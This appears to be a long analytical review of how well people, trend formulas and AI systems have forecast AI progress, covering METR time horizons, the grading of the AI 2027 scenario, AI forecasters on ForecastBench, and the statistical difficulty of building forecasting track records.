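After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the group with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a gap of about one participant in a trial this size. If the true rate were 7%, chance would often move the result by three percentage points, so one repeat couldn't show which of those forecasters was right.

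### A virology test that AI had already passed

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found a large error in the other direction. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025.

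The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and the forecasters didn't know that SecureBio was already testing AI systems on these problems. The median forecast was at least five years too late, because a model announced around the start of the survey could do what they were asked to predict. The forecasters may have misjudged what AI could already do as much as how fast it would improve.

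The result could still exaggerate how pessimistic the experts were, because on questions about dates, the forecasts that were too late are the first to be shown to be wrong. The test was one of thirteen capability scenarios in the study, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that only one other had probably been reached. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

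### Recruiters and an AI interviewer

These results seem to suggest that people overestimate how useful AI is and underestimate its test scores. A large experiment on job interviews doesn't fit this pattern. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

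Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters predicted that the AI would conduct lower-quality interviews, a third predicted fewer job offers, and half predicted that new hires would be less likely to stay. But 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI received offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month.

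The recruiters' errors were smaller than they appear, because about half had predicted similar offer rates and the actual difference was one extra offer per hundred applicants. Recruiters may have been reluctant to predict that a machine would do part of their job better than they did. Even so, most of them were too pessimistic about a practical use of AI, unlike the programmers in METR's trial, who were too optimistic about a different use.

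Together, the METR trial, the laboratory trial and the interview experiment show that people who know a job well can misjudge AI's effect on it in either direction. These studies can't show which direction is more common or how large the typical error is. The 88 outside experts in METR's study all forecast the same quantity, so their forecasts are only one test of expert opinion. Studies like these may attract more attention when the predictions turn out wrong, which would make forecasters look worse than they are.

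### Measured results and platform resolutions

Platforms treat each resolution as exact when they score forecasts, but an experiment gives an estimate with an error of its own. If the measurement is unbiased and its error is unrelated to the forecast, then

Expected squared error = (forecast − true effect)² + variance of the measurement

The interval in METR's first trial implies a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so measurement noise would add roughly 90 to the expected squared error. The programmers' forecast missed by 43 points, a squared error of 1,849, which is far too large for noise to explain. In the laboratory trial, noise could account for the whole gap between the forecast and measured ratios.

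A measured result also depends on the people, tasks and tools in the experiment. An economist could have been right that AI sped up most programmers in early 2025 but wrong about these 16. Still, estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI requires an experiment, because leaderboards and company announcements don't include that information.

The two kinds of answer can also seem to conflict. The forecast was too low on the AI Digest question about biological risk, which resolved yes because OpenAI raised its own rating. Epoch AI links that underestimate to the institute's virology study, which it says showed that experts had underestimated how much AI helps people with biology. But that study compared AI's score on a test with virologists' scores. The laboratory trial did measure how much AI helped people, and forecasters had expected it to help more than it did. OpenAI's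 rating may still have been justified, since it concerned later models and used a different standard from the trial's, which was completing three tasks in eight weeks.

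## Trend models and AI systems as forecasters

The forecasts discussed so far all relied on human judgement. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the trend, so researchers have reason to try formulas instead. Some have fitted curves to past results, and others have built AI systems that make forecasts.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

A score on a benchmark can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through past scores eventually gives an impossible answer. Forecasters usually fit a curve that is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%:

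Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*))

Here *x* is either the date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train the model, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit past scores. The same equation can be written as

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *ax* + *b*

The forecaster converts each past record score p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), draws a straight line through the results, extends it and converts back to scores. Suppose the best score was 20% one January and 50% the next. The log-odds are −1.39 and 0, so the line reaches 1.39 a year later, which is a score of 80%, and 2.77 the year after, which is 94%. A straight line through the raw scores would give 80% and then 110%.

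The method is sensitive to small errors when scores are still low. If the record rises from 2% to 4% in a year, the curve reaches 26% three years later. If the earlier score was really 3%, the curve reaches only 9%. MATH was near this stage in 2021, when the best system scored 6.9%, so a curve might have missed the jump that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters. A 2024 study by David Owen also found limits to how well benchmark scores can be predicted. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Owen's study, computing power predicted the combined score on a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks.

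Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of the method. Two predicted the benchmark score directly from computing power or release date. The other four first used a straight line to predict a model's general ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that into a benchmark score. The measure of general ability was either a rating based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers or a combined score on other benchmarks.

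They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each version to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error for record-setting models on six benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
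| Through chatbot ratings | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through other benchmarks | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The release date probably did well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. It is also public, whereas companies now rarely publish how much computing power they use. But some test periods lasted only two months, and an error of 8 points isn't impressive if scores hardly moved in that time. The test compared the formulas only with one another, so it can't show whether they would have beaten people or the "no change" rule.

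### The curve against the crowd

Pimpale and colleagues provided a better test in February 2025, when they published dated predictions made with the method that uses chatbot ratings. Three of the predictions cover benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, which respondents had completed shortly before.

| Benchmark | Curve's forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Outcome at end of 2025 |
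|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve was slightly more accurate than the survey on the first two benchmarks and much less accurate on the third. It reached an RE-Bench score of 1, which matches an expert's solution, around December 2026, but the best actual score had passed 1 by the end of 2025. The 95% interval for the predicted date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be very useful.

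The RE-Bench comparison puts the curve at a slight disadvantage. The curve's data came from tests in which METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of each model, while the survey counted the best result anyone achieved. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for the new reasoning models, which use more computing power while answering. Most survey respondents had seen the announcement of one such model, o3, before they answered.

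The paper's second forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 54%, was for models in a simple setup without special tuning. The two forecasts differ by 33 points, far more than the error in either row of percentages above, so deciding what to forecast mattered more than fitting the curve.

Individual benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two, which limits how far ahead a trend fitted to one of them can forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that each score depends on the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

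Ho and colleagues then checked what someone extending the line in September 2024 would have predicted for the following year. The forecast would have been slightly too low. They deliberately chose that date as a hard case because it was just before reasoning models appeared.

A larger change may have followed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's version of this scale. Anyone who extended Anthropic's old trend would have predicted only about half of the gain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did little better, as he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's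 report.

Formulas can also detect such changes, but not very reliably. Ho and colleagues' method indicated that progress had nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. On simulated data with no change in speed, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no ceiling of 100%, which makes it popular for long-range forecasts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second choices to projects of 30 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks while METR timed them, and each AI model attempted each task about eight times. For every model, the researchers fitted the curve

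Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is typically four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, a model with a horizon of one hour completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and a little over a third of two-hour tasks.

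The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who knew the code might need much less time.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend takes one line:

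Later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / 207)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so a doubling time of 207 days gives a forecast of 60 × 2^(273/207), or about 150 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 and also uses a faster doubling time of four months, which Kwa and colleagues' data had suggested for the period since 2024.

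| Model | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every four months | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

Both times, the long-run trend was too slow and the faster trend was within the interval. The better trend is easy to choose in hindsight, but in March 2025 Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster one, which rested on seven models, and they based their central forecast on the longer record. Even with a formula to calculate the forecast, a person still had to decide how much past data to use.

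Kwa and colleagues' main forecast was of when AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Extending it from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon gives spring 2028 at the same doubling time, or spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months. One year of data therefore moved the forecast to before the start of its original interval. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the interval didn't allow for changes in the trend.

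### When the measure changes

The comparison for Opus 4.5 also depends on which tasks METR used. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, and the figures above use the new set. On the old set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, so the trend predicted 140 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its measured horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The forecast was therefore within the interval on the old tasks, although the same method missed the interval on the new ones.

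METR's revision lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems measured on both the old and new sets and found a slope of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling on the old set corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement, which seems right, and a forecaster who doesn't name the version can't be scored fairly.

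Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from AI systems moving through this easier range.

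*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) replaces the exponential trend with an S-shaped curve, in which progress slows unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The S-shaped curve fitted past data better than the exponential, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier to get. The two curves gave similar projections until about July 2026, so they were hard to tell apart using earlier data. METR rejects the S-shaped curve because METR has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

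Measurement became much harder just as the curves were due to separate. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR says measurements above 16 hours on its January task set are unreliable.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which supports METR's curve so far. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

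An accurate forecast of the time horizon can still mislead people about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the work, and the essay also adjusted OpenAI's figures. The essay is better evidence against using the horizon to predict workplace performance than against the trend itself.

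### The grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combined trend models with its authors' judgement to describe AI's progress month by month. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave the scenario's first year an overall grade of about 0.65, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast.

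The forecast for METR's 80% time horizon has two grades. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in one central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error. The 1.04 grade is useful for judging the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast because readers in 2025 saw the graph.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
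|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best SWE-bench Verified score had been 72%, and it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario predicted revenue much better than the AI Digest respondents, who forecast about half the actual combined revenue of three companies.

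The authors graded their own predictions, and several grades depended on their choices. They averaged the results by category because 7 of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering mean of 0.75 and median of 0.84. No outside measurement settled whether AI's contribution to research was on schedule. They graded it as behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was contributing when they started.

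They judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on pace, but such descriptions are harder to grade. One described how companies train models to follow a written specification, which the authors admitted was already true when they published the scenario. Another put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the lead was two months at most.

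The scenario may score worse after 2025, even if it did well for that year, because it predicts that progress will speed up. Its central trajectory puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos at about 4 hours at most. Reaching 120 hours would take about five doublings in less than eight months.

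### AI systems that make forecasts

A language model can also answer forecasting questions directly, usually by searching for news and combining several attempts. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters by Brier score. Half of the comparison uses questions generated from data series such as share prices, and the other half uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

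A simple trend line did well at predicting when AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. In October 2025 the superforecasters led by 0.017. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, so at that pace the gap would close in 0.017 / 0.015 ≈ 1.1 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected a tie in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a probable tie in July 2026, four months before the projected date.

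The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise about 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The superforecasters had forecast different questions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

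*AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that the system it describes had statistically tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Metaculus found a similar result in an early 2026 tournament that compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points.

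Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the claim of a tie. Its *Not So Fast* argues that some of the "market questions" can be answered from a database alone, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also objects that AI systems may copy the market prices they receive, which is easy to test by using the market price as a baseline.

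Dominus (2026) ran that test on the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had evaluated by 11 August, nearly all of them AI systems. On market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none clearly beat it. With so many forecasters, about 26 would appear to beat the price at the usual 5% level by luck alone, so Dominus required stronger evidence. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to clearly beating the price. If neither clearly improves on the price, a tie between them on these questions is little evidence about their independent judgement.

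### AI systems on questions about AI

These contests cover economics, conflict, sport and many other subjects, so an overall tie doesn't establish that there would be a tie on questions about AI. The human forecasters in earlier sections were often much better at some subjects than others, and the same may be true of AI systems.

The closest test is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions across eight fields. It tested six models on advances that occurred after their training data ended. The models correctly predicted whether a described advance would happen between 45% and 53% of the time, while always answering no would have been correct 57% of the time. They were much better at choosing which of four methods would work.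 GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The questions may be part of the problem. Some of the false ones were real findings with a detail changed, so answering correctly could depend more on knowing a fine point of pharmacology than on judging how fast science moves.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for GPT-4o. The test has the same early-resolution bias as Metaculus's date questions, because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. The late predictions therefore may not show that the models underestimate AI progress as people have. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so any date it gave more than seven months after that was bound to be too late.

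Wu and colleagues also tested the models on a sample of 500 advances while letting them search for material from before their training data ended. Many errors remained, but the forecasts improved, so Cassi's system, which searches for up-to-date information, might do better than these six models. The main results pool all eight fields, so they don't show how well AI systems predict progress in AI itself.

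## Why track records on AI questions are hard to build

A forecaster's score on AI questions is partly luck, whether the forecaster is a person, a formula or an AI system. Most published scores are based on a few dozen questions, and simple arithmetic shows how much luck can affect a score based on so few.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster says 29% on every question and is perfectly calibrated, so 29% of the events happen. Her Brier score is 0.71² = 0.504 on each event that happens and 0.29² = 0.084 on each one that doesn't. On average she can expect

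0.29 × 0.504 + 0.71 × 0.084 ≈ 0.206

This is almost the same as the 0.207 that the Metaculus crowd scored on 64 yes/no questions about AI, the figure at the centre of the "near chance" dispute. Her scores on single questions vary a lot around that average:

Standard deviation per question = (0.504 − 0.084) × √(0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 0.19

Averaging over 64 independent questions divides this by √64, giving a standard error of about 0.024. Her expected lead over a constant forecast of 50% is 0.25 − 0.206 = 0.044, or about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 usually required for significance at the 5% level. Even though she is better than a coin flip, her results would fall short of significance slightly more than half the time.

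For an 80% chance of passing the test, she needs

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.842) × 0.1906 / 0.0441)² ≈ 147 questions

The AI Digest survey produced ten scored questions for 2025. At that rate, 147 would take about 15 years.

The number depends heavily on the comparison. The table repeats the calculation for two others.

| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts of 10% against a constant 50% | About 18 |
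| Calibrated forecasts of 29% against a constant 50% | About 147 |
| Calibrated forecasts of 70% against someone who says 60% each time | About 660 |

A forecaster can get the encouraging result in the top row just by knowing that the events are rare. The bottom row is closer to what people want to know when they choose between two forecasters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of forecasts to explain why testing forecasters takes so many questions. According to *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary by their company, FutureSearch, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

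A simulation in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* gave similar results. It compared a perfect forecaster with several copies whose probabilities contained random errors, and repeated the contest 1,000 times. With 100 questions, the standard test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

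One reader wondered whether a difference matters if 100 questions aren't enough to detect it. The simulation's author replied that being consistently wrong by ten points does matter. That seems right for anyone who relies on the forecasts repeatedly, since small errors add up over many decisions.

### Why 64 questions may be worth nine

All these figures assume that the outcomes are independent, and so did the simulation that Metaculus used to defend its score. If the outcomes tend to move together, the effective number of questions is smaller:

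Effective number = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1))

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores on any two questions. The denominator is a standard correction in education research, where students in the same group tend to resemble one another. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. The value for AI forecasts may be quite different, so the 0.1 used here is only an assumption.

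With a correlation of 0.1, 64 questions carry as much information as 64 / 7.3, or about nine, independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.024 to 0.064, which is larger than the 0.044 lead the forecaster is trying to demonstrate. Adding questions hardly helps. A thousand would be equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or ten in this case. A forecaster could reach the equivalent of 147 independent questions only if the correlation were below 0.007.

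Applying one correlation to every pair of Metaculus's questions is probably too pessimistic, because they covered laws, funding and publication counts as well as AI capabilities. If the 64 questions fell into eight unrelated groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they would provide as much information as about 38 independent questions. A set of the same size with only benchmark questions could easily have a correlation above 0.1 and provide as much information as fewer than nine.

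AI outcomes are likely to move together because a few companies build the leading models, these companies depend on the same supply of chips, and one new model can break several records at once. In Steinhardt's contest, GPT-4 determined the results on both MATH and MMLU in 2023. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability.

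Correlated benchmark scores don't guarantee correlated forecasting errors. A forecaster who correctly predicts the growth in general ability will still make errors specific to each benchmark, and these may be mostly unrelated. But if general ability grows faster than the forecaster expected, the forecasts will probably be too low on every benchmark.

### Questions that nobody settles

The sample also shrinks when questions go unresolved. After an outside analyst scored Metaculus's AI questions in July 2021, the person who had written many of the unresolved ones contacted the analyst to say he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue questions within a few weeks. Eighteen months later he hadn't done so, nor had he replied when the analyst asked about it. Another 40 questions would have enlarged the analyst's sample of 64 by more than 60%.

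In Metaculus's prize tournament, 42 of the 111 questions still had no clear resolution in June 2023, though some were not yet due. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of questions across its whole site, usually because the wording was ambiguous or the data never appeared.

The missing questions may also differ from the resolved ones. Bosse and colleagues found that some of the hardest questions to resolve required establishing that an obscure event had *not* happened. Companies announce new records but not that an old record still stands, so a backlog of overdue questions may contain a higher share of "no" answers than the resolved set. If so, the 2021 analysis understated how often the crowd expected developments that didn't happen.

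Checking an answer takes fairly little work. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert to resolve 100 questions. With help from AI, the expert took 13 minutes per question on average, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. At that average pace, one person could resolve 40 overdue questions in about nine hours. The Metaculus backlog probably lasted because nobody had the job of clearing it.

### When the measure changes

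Other questions resolve, but on a different measure from the one forecasters had in mind. One example is OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks in the AI Digest survey. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, half a year after respondents had forecast the year-end score, and later revised another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks also use live web data, so they can become easier or harder without anyone editing them.

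The OSWorld result also changed after the year was over, when Epoch AI raised the best score it had reported for the end of 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so its error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

RE-Bench has a similar weakness. The winning score of 1.13 came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. If the model had averaged 0.8 on the other two, its full score would have been 1.04, and the median forecast of 1.1 would have been too high instead of slightly too low. But Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better than Gemini if anyone had tested them.

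Results can also depend on who runs the test, as when OpenAI reported a higher FrontierMath score for o3 than Epoch AI measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. This is a good reason for a forecasting question to specify whose measurement counts, though it doesn't prove that the higher score was wrong.

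Public leaderboards decide many forecasting questions about which AI model is best, but they can rank a different version of a model from the one released. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to the leaderboard LM Arena was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the version it released. A forecaster could have judged the released model correctly and still mispredicted Maverick's rank.

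Companies can also remove the measure a question depends on. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, which left the AI Digest question about it without an answer. Respondents had given a 40% chance that the rating would rise. Their Brier score on the other three risk questions was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 a constant 50% forecast would get. With the fourth question, their score would have been 0.283 if the rating had risen and 0.233 if it hadn't, so the missing answer would have determined whether they beat a constant 50% on the four questions.

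Forecasters could avoid some of this trouble by choosing older, more stable benchmarks, but these soon stop being informative, because next year's record is easy to forecast when there is almost no room left for improvement. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s.

### Questions that rest on opinion

Some of the most important questions about AI have no agreed measure, so organisers sometimes ask people to forecast what a group of judges will think. In the first wave of LEAP, the monthly expert panel, organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then asked what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

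The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The organisers first reported these figures as probabilities, as though the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. They corrected the wording after readers objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

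The two statements can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share of the panel she should expect to choose it is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule.

| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
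| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (squared error) | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (absolute error) | 20% |

The forecaster gets her best expected score by giving the average of the possible results if she is scored by squared error, and the median if she is scored by absolute error. The median here is the 20% she expects in the likelier case. LEAP uses squared error, according to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, from which these figures are adapted.

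The correction fixed the report's description of the question, but it remained unclear which question people had answered. The question text, including the three scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what to forecast. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. Others probably did too, since the organisers themselves had confused the two versions.

The organisers asked about the panel because people may never agree on whether progress up to 2030 was "rapid", so a direct question would have no clear resolution, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. The organisers also argued that the mistake had little effect on their results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Although titotal agreed that this was a fair point, only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in a broad sense, and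 the question about the panel was one of them.

Answers that can be scored can still be hard to interpret. One expert might answer 50% because he thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another might answer 50% because he thinks the panel will choose almost at random. They would get the same score in 2030 despite having very different beliefs about AI.

The panel may also struggle to agree on what has happened. Yarrow Bouchard, the reader who first noticed the mistake, thought there was less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI would reach even the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030. One of the organisers recalled other people saying that AI already had those abilities. When opinions about the present differ this much, the vote could depend as much on who is voting as on how far AI has advanced.

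### Grading without probabilities

Even when the outcome is clear, the grading rules can change how good a record looks. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its authors grade them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, they counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

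| Treatment of partly correct predictions | All 69 predictions | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 48% | 20% |
| Count as half right | 57% | 45% |
| Count as right | 67% | 70% |

The State of AI Report's predictions made in 2025 look like its worst set under the strictest grading rule and better than its average under the most generous one. The report publishes the first two totals and a reason for every verdict, and it advises readers to be suspicious of the partial grades because the authors grade themselves. This is more open than most AI commentary, and a sceptical reader can regrade the whole list.

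Readers can't calculate a Brier score because the predictions have no probabilities. Getting 48% fully right would be excellent calibration if the authors thought each prediction had about a 50% chance, but terrible if they were 90% sure of each one. It is also unclear how hard the predictions were. The authors say that most concerned unusual events, and that someone who always predicted nothing unusual would have scored well. Getting half of them right would be impressive if each event had a one-in-ten chance, but nobody recorded the odds beforehand.

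Under a strict deadline, a forecast also counts as wrong if the event happens late. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The 2023 report's prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also marked wrong after a year and later came true. It was right to mark both wrong, since otherwise any prediction could stay open until it succeeded. Probabilities for one, three and five years would have given the forecasters some credit for expecting the right event too soon.

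The results by subject rest on very few predictions. In a July 2026 breakdown of 59 predictions, the authors scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, counting partly correct predictions as half right. Only four predictions were about geopolitics, so getting one more right instead of wrong would have raised that score to 63%.

### Slow feedback and old records

People who make long-range forecasts may have retired by the time those forecasts resolve. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied political forecasts from research that began in 1988 and expanded in 1997. They analyzed the forecasts in 2022 and 2023, at least 25 years after the forecasters had answered. With the same 25-year wait, a similar study of the AI forecasts in LEAP's first wave would appear in 2050.

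Older forecasts can't make up for the lack of a track record. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found that they provided little evidence about accuracy, partly because they were often too vague to judge.

Track records are even harder to build for human-level AI, because it can arrive only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a record of resolved forecasts about it, and that good calibration on precise short-term questions may not carry over to a vague long-term one. There is no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The 2022 tournament also found no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about AI risk.

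People sometimes repeat errors in existing track records after a correction is published. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts predicted AI no better than non-experts, but Grace later showed that the comparison rested on a mistake. The same RAND review, published in 2026, cites the finding ten years after Grace's correction.

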